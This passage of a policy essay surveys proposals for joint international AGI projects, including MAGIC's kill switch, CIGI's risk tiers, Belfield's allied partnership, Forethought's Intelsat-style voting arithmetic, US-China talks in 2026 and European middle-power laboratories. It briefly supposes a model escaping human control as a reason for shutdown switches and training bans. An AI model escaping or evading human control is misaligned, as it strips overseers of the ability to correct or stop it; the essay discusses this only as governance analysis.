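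The next premise is that a single supervised developer could stop when it had to. A monopoly removes the fear of losing to a competitor, but other reasons to hurry remain. Members that have paid for the project will want medicines and economic growth from it, and its scientists will want to finish their work. A government that suspects a secret project abroad will want the consortium to go faster. As a safeguard, MAGIC would stop work by default until there is proof of safety. Miotti also wants a "kill switch", a system to detect danger, alert officials, and halt training or withdraw a model from use. Officials would practise using it, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The proposal is vague about who could use the switch if the members disagreed.

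A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, would have an international organisation gather most frontier chips at a few remote, monitored sites. Roughly 30% of the member states could together shut a site down remotely, and in an extreme case a single state could attack it with missiles. This would make the organisation hard to capture, but a minority could also stop useful work, and peace would depend on nobody misjudging what counts as an extreme case.

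The assumption that the monopoly could be enforced has weakened the most over time. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, and governments can monitor 30 organisations. But a compute cap limits capability only indirectly, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that amount falls to a third of its level every year, which is close to common estimates, the cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years to hold capability constant. A server with eight H100 chips can do that much computation in about two weeks. Developers also now get much of a model's ability from later rounds of training and from letting it work longer on each question, which a cap on the initial training run would miss.

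Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw the problem and propose lowering the threshold over time. That would keep the ban effective, but a rule that covered 30 organisations would come to cover thousands of universities and ordinary firms. Control over new chips would last longer, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. It would be hardest to apply to a government with its own chip factories, which China is building.

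### When a training run is too dangerous for anyone

A simple objection to any monopoly project is that a training run too dangerous for a company doesn't obviously become safe when it moves to an international laboratory. A model that escapes human control is dangerous no matter who owns the data centre.

The case for a monopoly depends on where the danger comes from. A training run has some unavoidable risk of disaster even in careful hands, and haste and poor security in a competitive industry add to it. A monopoly is useful when the unavoidable risk is below the highest level governments will accept but the total risk is above it. If the unavoidable risk alone exceeds that limit, nobody should do the run, and if the total is below the limit, a licensed company can do it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, a common ceiling for the yearly chance of severe core damage at a nuclear power plant.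 The consortium should then handle a run with an unavoidable risk of 1 in 50,000 and an added competitive risk of 1 in 1,000, but nobody should do a run with an unavoidable risk of 1 in 100.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, built this distinction into a proposed treaty. They work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their treaty would sort AI systems into four tiers:

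| Assessed risk to the world | Who may develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, under whatever national rules apply |
| Manageable | Licensed developers that meet common international standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards exist |

In principle, the ban in the last row answers the objection because it also applies to the laboratory. In practice, the answer depends on how many systems fall in the third row. There will be many if most of the danger comes from competition, but there may be almost none if it comes from not knowing how to control very capable AI, because those systems will fall in the fourth row.

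Nobody can measure these risks well yet. The CIGI paper proposes using the most pessimistic reasonable estimates until the science improves, and Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. A consortium that followed its own rules would therefore train nothing beyond the existing frontier at first. For some years, MAGIC would do research while enforcing a ban on training more advanced systems.

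### Why build anything at all?

Governments strong enough to stop all other frontier training could also choose not to run a joint project themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning frontier training for everyone, but acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues for building frontier AI by contrasting it with nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up its medical, scientific and economic uses, which Goldstein and Salib expect to matter even more than the military ones. This argument is weaker for MAGIC, whose first products would be narrow scientific tools. Such tools might provide much of the benefit without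 general-purpose systems, although nobody knows how much.

A better argument for having the project do research is that the ban on training elsewhere may not last. If better algorithms will eventually let a small group train a dangerous model in secret, the world needs to find a safe design and develop defences first. The 1946 planners gave their proposed atomic authority a research role for a related reason. Sharing the results also gives states a reason to join.

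Building AGI is risky, though, because someone could steal or seize the weights. The ban will probably fail, which is also a reason to do safety research first, with small models, and justifies building AGI only if that research succeeds.

### Brundage's pooled civilian project

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, wants many of the same benefits without starting from a worldwide ban. His proposed civilian project would begin with a few companies and countries and gradually become the leading developer. Smaller projects would continue outside it. Early on, rival frontier projects might also be legal in countries that had not joined.

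Brundage puts security first, because pooling knowledge before securing it would help thieves as much as members. The members would develop chips and data centres able to protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. They would then pool their safety research, have each company's experts attack the others' models, and agree how much risk to accept at each stage. They would do all this before combining their compute and secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute that AI, sometimes in weaker versions. The stages would overlap in practice.

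Members could commit resources gradually, so none would have to risk everything at once. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then increase its share to 3%. Members could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed. This gradual approach is more realistic than asking every government to ban frontier training on the same day. But it assumes that early members gain something from a small project while their competitors keep most of their resources outside it.

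A large lead would achieve some of what a ban would. If the project were far ahead, it could slow down for safety without being overtaken, and a reckless outsider could not catch up just by cutting corners. Brundage acknowledges that the strength of the outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down. He also accepts that some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, might be dangerous in anyone's hands, however large the project's lead.

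Brundage acknowledges that his project resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way, but he hopes that AI's private-sector origins and concentrated chip supply will lead to a different outcome. He leaves it to others to work out the rules for selling the results, and he is unsure what to do about military uses. He also warns that a badly designed project could concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes against centralising because of this risk.

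### CIGI's joint laboratory

The later CIGI proposal, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), is mainly about how to run the laboratory that the four-tier treaty would need. It assumes a future in which governments have become willing to cooperate much more closely than they do now. It compares a joint laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project" inside one country, then covers the joint laboratory's functions, governance and security, including how to prevent leaks of sensitive information. It also plans for emergencies in which the laboratory would have to identify and respond to global security threats from advanced AI.

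The proposal models the project's daily operations on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists use sealed suits or cabinets to study viruses such as Ebola. These laboratories are a sensible precedent for containment, and they show that governments already allow very dangerous research under strict rules. But they offer no precedent for a monopoly, because many countries run them and none needs the others' permission to build one.

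Smallpox controls are a closer precedent for a monopoly on frontier training. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, to keep the virus, but in 2014 staff clearing out a storage room at a US government research campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of it. Copies of a valuable AI model would be much harder to account for, since almost nobody wants smallpox and the virus has no commercial use.

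### What American and Chinese participation would require

The project would have a monopoly only if both the United States and China joined. Washington would have to stop American companies from training frontier models on their own, settle what their shareholders would get in return, and share control of a technology in which the United States leads. Beijing would have to halt its own frontier projects and open its data centres to foreign inspectors, probably including some that the military uses. If the ban took effect before the sharing, Beijing might see it as a way to freeze the American lead, much as Moscow saw the timetable in the Baruch Plan. Both governments would also have to trust the same staff, and a vetting system that satisfied both countries' intelligence services might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

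Goldstein and Salib propose a more limited bargain between the two countries. They would merge a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments direct their AI investment to the merged laboratory. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split roughly equally the inference compute, which is the computing power that runs finished models.

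The reasoning is that a leader could end the race at any time by sharing its model. A promise to share isn't credible on its own, because either side could hide a better model. A joint laboratory solves this only while it is the best in the world. Each government could still use what its scientists learned there in a secret project at home, so the agreement would also need inspections. The United States may find it even harder to accept an equal split of compute, since it would have to give up its largest advantage.

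Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Brundage is more hopeful. He would start with the United States, its closest intelligence partners and the main chip-making countries, but thinks the project would soon have to address the question of China. He suggests keeping weights and some key algorithms secret while being open about most other things, so that Beijing can see what the project is doing. Forethought also prefers a coalition to a global project under the United Nations. A UN project would be more legitimate, but it might stall in the Security Council and require more concessions to authoritarian governments. However, a coalition is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

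### Where the two governments stand in late 2026

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese government's text says "AI" throughout, so the name does not imply a commitment on systems beyond human ability.

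Neither government's announcement mentions inspections, joint research or a limit on training. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. A crisis channel could still be useful. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, weeks before a partial ban on nuclear tests but nine years before the first limits on their strategic missiles.

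Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen in November 2026 by agreeing that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

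## A project led by the United States with its allies

A project without China would be easier to start but would leave China as a rival. Most advocates of such a project begin with a national American effort and then ask whether allies should join.

### Calls for a national project

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

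Under the recommendation, Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority under American defence-procurement rules, so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first. General Groves had a similar claim on scarce materials in the 1940s, but he ran the bomb project for the army, whereas the commission would leave the work to companies. The recommendation does not mention foreign partners, though elsewhere the commissioners call for an American-led coalition to align trade and investment policy.

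American policy since then has adopted the comparison more than the programme. In November 2025 President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order set up a platform for AI in science, for which the Energy Department was to connect government supercomputers with federal research data, train models for particular sciences, and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and critical materials. Under the order's only clause on foreign partners, the president's science adviser is to look for opportunities for scientific collaboration.

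Scientific American noted that the order set no budget. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That is about $18 million per project. American companies expected to spend about 60 times the $5 billion total on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

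For frontier models, the government has mostly relied on the companies. In the autumn of 2026 Trump announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to, in effect, police themselves. Days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force's task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not specify its powers.

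The US government therefore has no AGI project that allies could join. Anyone who wants a project with allies has to persuade it to start one and share it.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, says people have repeatedly asked him whether the United States should include its allies "when" it does a Manhattan Project for AI. He thinks it should, and proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States. He wrote this plan in September 2024 and released it in July 2025 as part of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The other members could be Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, such as the Netherlands and France. The companies could include the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines TSMC needs. The main American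 AI and cloud companies would also take part.

Belfield expects the government to want the companies as willing partners. Nationalising them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expropriation would meet fierce legal and political opposition. The government would probably use the Defense Production Act, which mostly lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. So the companies would keep the chance to profit, and the government would arrange land, permits, electricity and security. The F-35 programme has a similar structure, with Lockheed Martin as lead contractor and firms from the partner countries working under it.

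He also uses the F-35 program to predict how the members would divide power. He considers unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks the American government would more likely make the decisions, with allies entitled only to be notified or consulted. Like the F-35 partners, they would have limited access, while the United States would have first use and the largest benefit. This would not be a joint project under the definition used so far, because Washington could override any vote the allies had on training or release.

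The partnership would start with a pilot. The members would commit to buying the next generation of chips, since other customers would already have ordered the current one. They would build a cluster in the United States, train one frontier model, and share access to it. If that went well, they would repeat this on a larger scale every one to two years. Later the remaining private and national projects would join. Belfield would not ban projects outside the partnership from training frontier models, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, which could give it a near-monopoly.

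Members could use the model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights and adapt them. Licensing would be much more valuable to an ally because it could keep running the model after a dispute with the United States. However, the United States would have less control over the model.

Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a national one on seven properties. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and some are hard to reconcile with his account of who would make decisions. He expects the partnership to be safer partly because it includes several decision-makers, but the arrangement he thinks most likely has only one.

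He answers that allies could raise concerns and withdraw if Washington ignored them. How much that would restrain Washington depends on the ally. Australia could take its future payments elsewhere, but the chips it had already paid for would stay in America. The Netherlands and Taiwan could delay the next cluster. Consulting allies would also force American officials to explain their plans to people outside their hierarchy, which might expose a bad idea before anyone acted on it. That is an advantage over the secrecy of the 1940s, although a president who had already decided could ignore their objections.

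The financial argument for including allies has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected a training run in 2030 to use up to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and to need tens of millions of chips, about five gigawatts of power, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought a company would have to risk its future on such a project. But American companies expected to spend that much on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, without a treaty among allies. Governments may still be needed if a single cluster comes to cost a trillion dollars, which he thinks is possible.

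He rejects a joint project with China mainly because frontier AI has military uses, unlike the research at CERN and ITER, and a Chinese partner would have too many opportunities to steal it. His partnership would extend the restrictions on advanced chips that keep China from competing at the frontier. The members could lower the risk of conflict by giving Beijing redacted safety-test results and letting it verify that they were keeping their commitments. He also argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would find it hard to win over allies and companies in secret.

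That argument is stronger if the allies can veto an attack. If they are only consulted, Beijing would have to assume that Washington could act without them. A larger lead shared with allies could also alarm China more than a smaller American lead, so the partnership would need to offer China more reassurance than a weaker project would.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would give allies votes. It mainly aims to win at least a short monopoly on developing AGI and to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. With a monopoly, the developer could slow down at dangerous moments, and even a few months might be valuable. The plan's definition of AGI is stricter than most because the AI must also work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

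The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Taiwan would not be a founder, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips, because Forethought wants China to be able to join later. China and Taiwan could both buy in as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". Large companies could also buy equity, which would give them a share of the profits but no votes.

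The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project was far enough ahead to slow down later. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the added control over it would be worth that. The plan makes sense only if the members do slow down. If they quarrelled, or were unwilling to give up their lead, they would have reached the dangerous stage earlier with no benefit.

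Under the draft treaty, members would generally stop training frontier models outside the project. A member could still allow a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP if the organisation approved it and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's original cap, and reaching it would take about a million H100 chips running for a month. The organisation could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

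The same limit would apply to countries that do not join. A country would be "in good standing" if it could show that it had not tried to exceed the threshold without permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it would get:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in AI-related products
- a share of the profits, and of resources that AI makes newly valuable
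- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty

Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. This penalty would become harsher as AI spread through the economy, since "AI-related" might eventually cover most manufactured goods. Imposing it would also cost members more, particularly if the target were China. Non-members that followed the rules would still have no right to buy frontier chips, which the treaty reserves for members.

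The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat when that organization moved to a permanent arrangement, but a country with majority control over AGI might be less willing to give it up.

Forethought presents all this as a tentative best guess. It expects an allied project to be more legitimate and less likely to lead to dictatorship than one run by the United States alone, but slower and harder to secure. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having grown more hesitant since writing the plan. AI may speed up its own development less than the author had assumed, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people want. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual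 institution.

### Who could outvote whom

The plan gives each government votes in proportion to its equity. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The organisation would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, and in the plan's summary they also need the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

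If all the equity carried votes, the United States would be almost 15 percentage points short of a two-thirds majority. The nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could then block a decision by voting no, unless the United States found support among the other members.

But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 points of equity would count, and the United States' 52 points would be 67.5% of them, giving it more than two thirds by itself. It would also have more than two thirds on the first day, before the organisation had sold any of the 23%, when the members would be choosing a developer and writing the rules for its models. Other countries would have to buy more than one point of the 23 to bring the United States below two thirds, since 52 is exactly two thirds of 78.

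| Who holds the 23% | US share of votes | All nine founders' share | US has two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 75.7% | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Companies, and the reserved 10% has no votes either | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The draft treaty supports leaving companies' equity out of the total, because it requires two thirds of "vote share" and companies' shares carry no votes. The summary's statement that the United States gets 52% of the votes is therefore true only if governments buy all the shares on sale.

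The last row of the table is also a plausible reading of the treaty. The treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, while it promises non-members in good standing a fraction of the profits. If the equity reserved for non-members has no votes, other countries would need to buy more than 11 points before the United States lost its two thirds of the vote.

The requirement for six founders would restrain the United States in all these cases. The Five Eyes are only five countries, so a major decision would need the agreement of at least one of the four chip countries, and those four could block it by voting together. However, the treaty text omits this requirement. Under the draft, if companies held most of the equity on sale, the United States could choose the developer, release the weights, turn away new members and amend the treaty without any ally's vote. The omission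 is probably a mistake, since both the summary and the detailed version of the plan include the requirement. Allies should still insist that the treaty include it. Intelsat's 1964 rule, which required a fixed margin above the largest member's votes, would protect them no matter who bought the shares.

Even with the founders' requirement restored, some important choices would need only a simple majority. The list of major decisions covers deployment, enforcement and limits on the values models may be given, but not starting a training run or approving outside runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States could therefore approve an American company's run and refuse a British one. As a safeguard, two thirds of the votes must agree a scaling policy, which sets the precautions a developer has to take before building more capable models. A strict policy could constrain the United States, but a vague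 one would leave allies with a say over release and very little over training.

Small founders might also lack a seat on the board, since only countries with more than 1% of the investment get one. Forethought does not specify how the eight would divide their 15%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2% of the total.

### Why the United States might agree

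The plan offers the United States money, foreign talent, a secure supply of chips and some protection against the abuse of power at home. Recent US policy suggests that the country can get most of these without giving its allies a vote.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If nobody pays for the reserved tenth of the equity, the United States would contribute about $580 billion, buyers of equity about $255 billion, and the eight allied founders about $165 billion. The allied founders' share is substantial, but private investors could supply it and would get no votes under the plan's rules. The United States has also found another way to raise money from allies. In a memorandum of September 2025, Japan promised $550 billion for American industries, including semiconductors and AI, in return for lower tariffs,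 and the American president chooses the projects.

Washington has pursued chip supplies in a similar way. Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners who approved the 2024 Manhattan Project recommendation, later joined the State Department and in December 2025 launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among its first signatories. The declaration commits signatories to cooperate on minerals, chips and infrastructure but gives them no share in anyone's models. An allied project could still secure firmer commitments, such as selling the most advanced chips only to the project, but Washington has not shown that it would give allies votes in return.

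The need for talent is a better argument that the United States should include allies than that it will. Many leading AI researchers working in America were born abroad, and Forethought suggests that they may become uneasy about helping one country dominate the rest. An international project might also recruit Americans who would refuse to work for their own government, especially under an unpopular president. But in September 2025 the administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and this suggests that it is not very worried about losing such people.

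Protection against the abuse of power is perhaps the best reason for Americans to want allies in the project. Foreign governments with votes would make it harder for a president to turn AGI against domestic opponents. But the president would have to negotiate the treaty, and one who planned to abuse the technology would be the least likely to sign it.

Whether the United States would lead a joint project depends heavily on what its leaders expect from AI. Forethought considers one scenario in which they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and another in which they expect it to improve itself explosively. It thinks the first scenario is more likely, but that a joint project is more likely in the second, where leaders would accept much larger sacrifices. When Trump announced his task force, he said that many people consider AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution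 and the internet. That is closer to the first scenario, though at its upper end. The White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance", a goal that fits poorly with sharing power.

### What allies could threaten

Allies could also try to use threats to discourage the United States from developing frontier AI alone. Some of the threats that Forethought lists, such as cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, are hard to imagine from Canada or the Netherlands. Others are economic and deserve more attention.

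The allies' most serious way to put pressure on the United States would be to withhold chips or the machines that make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. But it makes their light sources in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by blocking the supply of those parts. The United States has already used its influence to keep ASML from selling these machines to China. A Dutch embargo would also take time to do damage, since chip factories would keep running the machines they have. Taiwan could do damage much faster by stopping chip exports, but it is not among the project's founders, depends on American military support, and is helping to move some production to the United States. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona reached $165 billion in March 2025.

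Allies could instead threaten to sell to China. But doing so would help the country several of them fear most and undo the joint lead that the project needs in order to slow down safely.

American AI companies would lose a great deal of revenue if the allies closed their markets to them, and the EU's market is large enough to matter. But when Canada tried a milder measure, a tax on large technology companies, Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A country acting alone has little chance of winning such a dispute. A group might do better, provided that Washington could not make separate deals with its members.

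Forethought replies that when AGI is close, governments would fear losing all their power and might take risks that now look absurd. It adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan would require little of the United States, which would still control most decisions. The first reply is reasonable, although American leaders under the same pressure would probably become less willing to share.

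The plan's main difficulty is that the United States would most readily accept a version in which its own votes were always enough, and that version would offer allies little beyond profits and access. The provisions that would bind the United States are the founders' consent, the splitting of model weights among the founders, and shared switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. In June 2026 the US government showed that it was ready to restrict exports of American models, which gives allies more reason to demand such protections but also makes it less likely that they will get them.

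The allies' remaining threat is to build a rival project. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls it very much a second-best option and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection for it. But the threat might be credible enough to win allies better terms, and they could begin the project without American consent. Forethought likewise wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington.

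## A project by countries other than the United States and China

Middle powers can start a joint project without waiting for the United States, and in December 2026 seven European governments launched a joint laboratory. Such a project starts with less money and fewer chips than one that includes the United States, and without the leading companies' research. It appeals to its members because the United States can't outvote them.

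### The argument from dependence

Advocates of a joint project forecast that frontier AI will become as necessary to an economy as electricity. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of it. Other governments can buy from those companies, on terms that the companies and their home governments set, or do without and let their industries and armed forces fall behind. Advocates conclude that these governments should develop their own frontier AI, and should do so with partners because none can afford to do it alone.

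A customer who uses a model on a foreign company's servers loses access as soon as the supplier closes the account. Most countries are content to import oil and airliners, but they have more time to respond if those supplies stop. Oil importers in the International Energy Agency keep reserves worth at least 90 days of net imports, and an airline can keep flying for a while after spare parts stop arriving. Ukraine experienced a similar cutoff in March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence sharing and access to commercial satellite images during a quarrel over peace talks, then restored both within about a week.

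The supplier's government may gain leverage without cutting off access. If a country's banks, hospitals and tax office all run on American models, both sides in a trade negotiation know that Washington could withdraw them.

The argument for independence is weaker for most uses of AI, because a country that is cut off loses only the difference between the best model and the next best one it can get. If the replacement is six months older, a hospital will hardly notice. A cyber-defence agency might notice quickly, since the newest models are better at finding and exploiting software flaws and an attacker may still have access to them. A cut-off also costs the supplier revenue and gives its customers a reason to leave for good. The case for independence is therefore strong for defence and security, but for the rest of the economy it depends on how large the gap between models becomes.

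### The June 2026 cut-off

This was mostly a hypothetical worry until the summer of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic launched its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to them, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the United States now has licensing in practice.

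Losing two new models for nineteen days was a minor disruption, since few customers can have come to rely on a model within three days of its launch. The episode matters more because it showed that the US government can restrict both Anthropic and OpenAI. Buying from several American companies therefore protects a customer, such as a European bank, if one company fails, but not if the government restricts them all.

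How much a country would lose depends on how it gets its AI:

| Source of the model | What a foreign government could cut off | What the country would keep |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's servers | All use, immediately | Nothing |
| Weights downloaded from a foreign developer | Later versions | The current model |
| Its own training on imported chips | New chips and replacements | The model and the installed chips |
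| Its own training on home-made chips | Some equipment and materials | The model and most of its production |

No country is fully in the last row. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its best chips. A middle-power project would move its members from the first row to the third. They would not be independent, but their position would be much better because they would have time to react to a cut-off, perhaps several years, before their chips became too old to be useful.

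A chip embargo is also a realistic possibility. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 allies, including five of the seven countries behind the new European laboratory (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands), but not the other two, Poland and Luxembourg. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

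### Pooling compute, talent and data

The Oxford *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025, makes the fullest general case for joint development by middle powers. It weighs the strategies open to what it calls "bridge powers" and favours a project in which they pool compute, talent and data, though some of these are easier to pool than others.

Governments can't easily combine their chips for one training run, because the chips are in different countries and of different makes. Finland hosts LUMI, a supercomputer with AMD chips, and Germany hosts JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The chips in a training run normally exchange results every few seconds, so a run works best in one place with very fast connections. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that groups of chips could communicate 500 times less often with little loss of quality,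 but they tested the method on models far smaller than those at the frontier. Unless such methods work at scale, the members will have to choose a single site for their largest runs, and every government will want to host it. They could still divide the smaller experiments among the other sites.

Researchers are harder to secure because they choose their own employers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no public laboratory can match. A public laboratory can offer freedom to publish, a life in Europe, Canada or Japan, and enough compute to do serious work, which most universities lack. Pooling resources helps because one laboratory with 10,000 chips is more attractive to an ambitious researcher than ten with 1,000 each. The advantage would disappear if every member insisted on a quota of posts and contracts,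 as governments in joint projects tend to do.

Middle powers may have most to offer in data. American companies have already collected most of the public web, but they do not have Finland's decades of health records or the archives of Europe's public broadcasters. Such data would help most with specialised models for medicine, industry or smaller languages, and would less obviously make a general-purpose model much more capable. Members would also need to agree on privacy, since a model can memorise parts of its training data and a member could not remove its citizens' records from the weights.

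### Two European designs

The plan from the International Center for Future Generations (CFG) is more specific about money and institutions. It proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years and tiered membership, which would let partners outside the core contribute and benefit without the same rights as core members. Tiered membership suits Europe because Britain has the continent's largest concentration of frontier researchers but is outside the EU, and some EU governments would not want to pay.

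The legal form mainly affects how fast the project can move. A treaty organisation like CERN has the firmest foundation, but each national parliament has to ratify the treaty, and CERN's convention took about 15 months to come into force after its members signed it. EU governments can also set up a joint undertaking, a public-private body under an EU regulation. The Commission proposed EuroHPC, the supercomputing partnership, in January 2018, and the governments approved it that September. A joint undertaking is quicker, but it gives the Commission a large role and has to follow EU budget and procurement rules, which suit a buyer of supercomputers better than a laboratory that needs to hire quickly.

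An "Airbus for AI" would be a company rather than a laboratory, with shareholders from several countries and loans from their governments. The French developer Mistral already trains large models, and the Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. Sales would test the quality of the company's models in a way that a laboratory lacks, because a model that nobody buys is probably not good enough.

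The comparison with Airbus fails on time and on the number of competitors. Airbus needed 34 years to overtake Boeing, and an airliner stays on sale for decades, but a frontier model may lead for only a few months. Airbus also faced a handful of American manufacturers, each of which took years to design a new aircraft, whereas a European AI company would face several competitors with much more capital. Companies that divide the work by country could also produce incompatible parts, as Airbus engineers did with the wiring of the A380. Finally, Airbus's founders knew what kind of product they needed to build, while a company set up in 2027 to build large language models might find by 2030 that customers wanted something else.

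European industry seems to want a narrower version. At the Tech Creators Summit in Paris in early December 2026, companies including Siemens, SAP, Nokia, Ericsson, Mistral, BMW, ASML and Airbus called for large-scale AI projects and better computing infrastructure. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) reported that they had drawn up eight projects. One approved plan is for a privately funded centre to design chips for robots, cars, aircraft and weapons, with the first designs due by 2028. The companies' projects are supposed to add €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP between 2030 and 2035, but their funding plans were not final. The projects concern industrial uses of AI more than frontier models, and are separate from the laboratory that governments launched at the same summit.

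### The European Future AI Initiative

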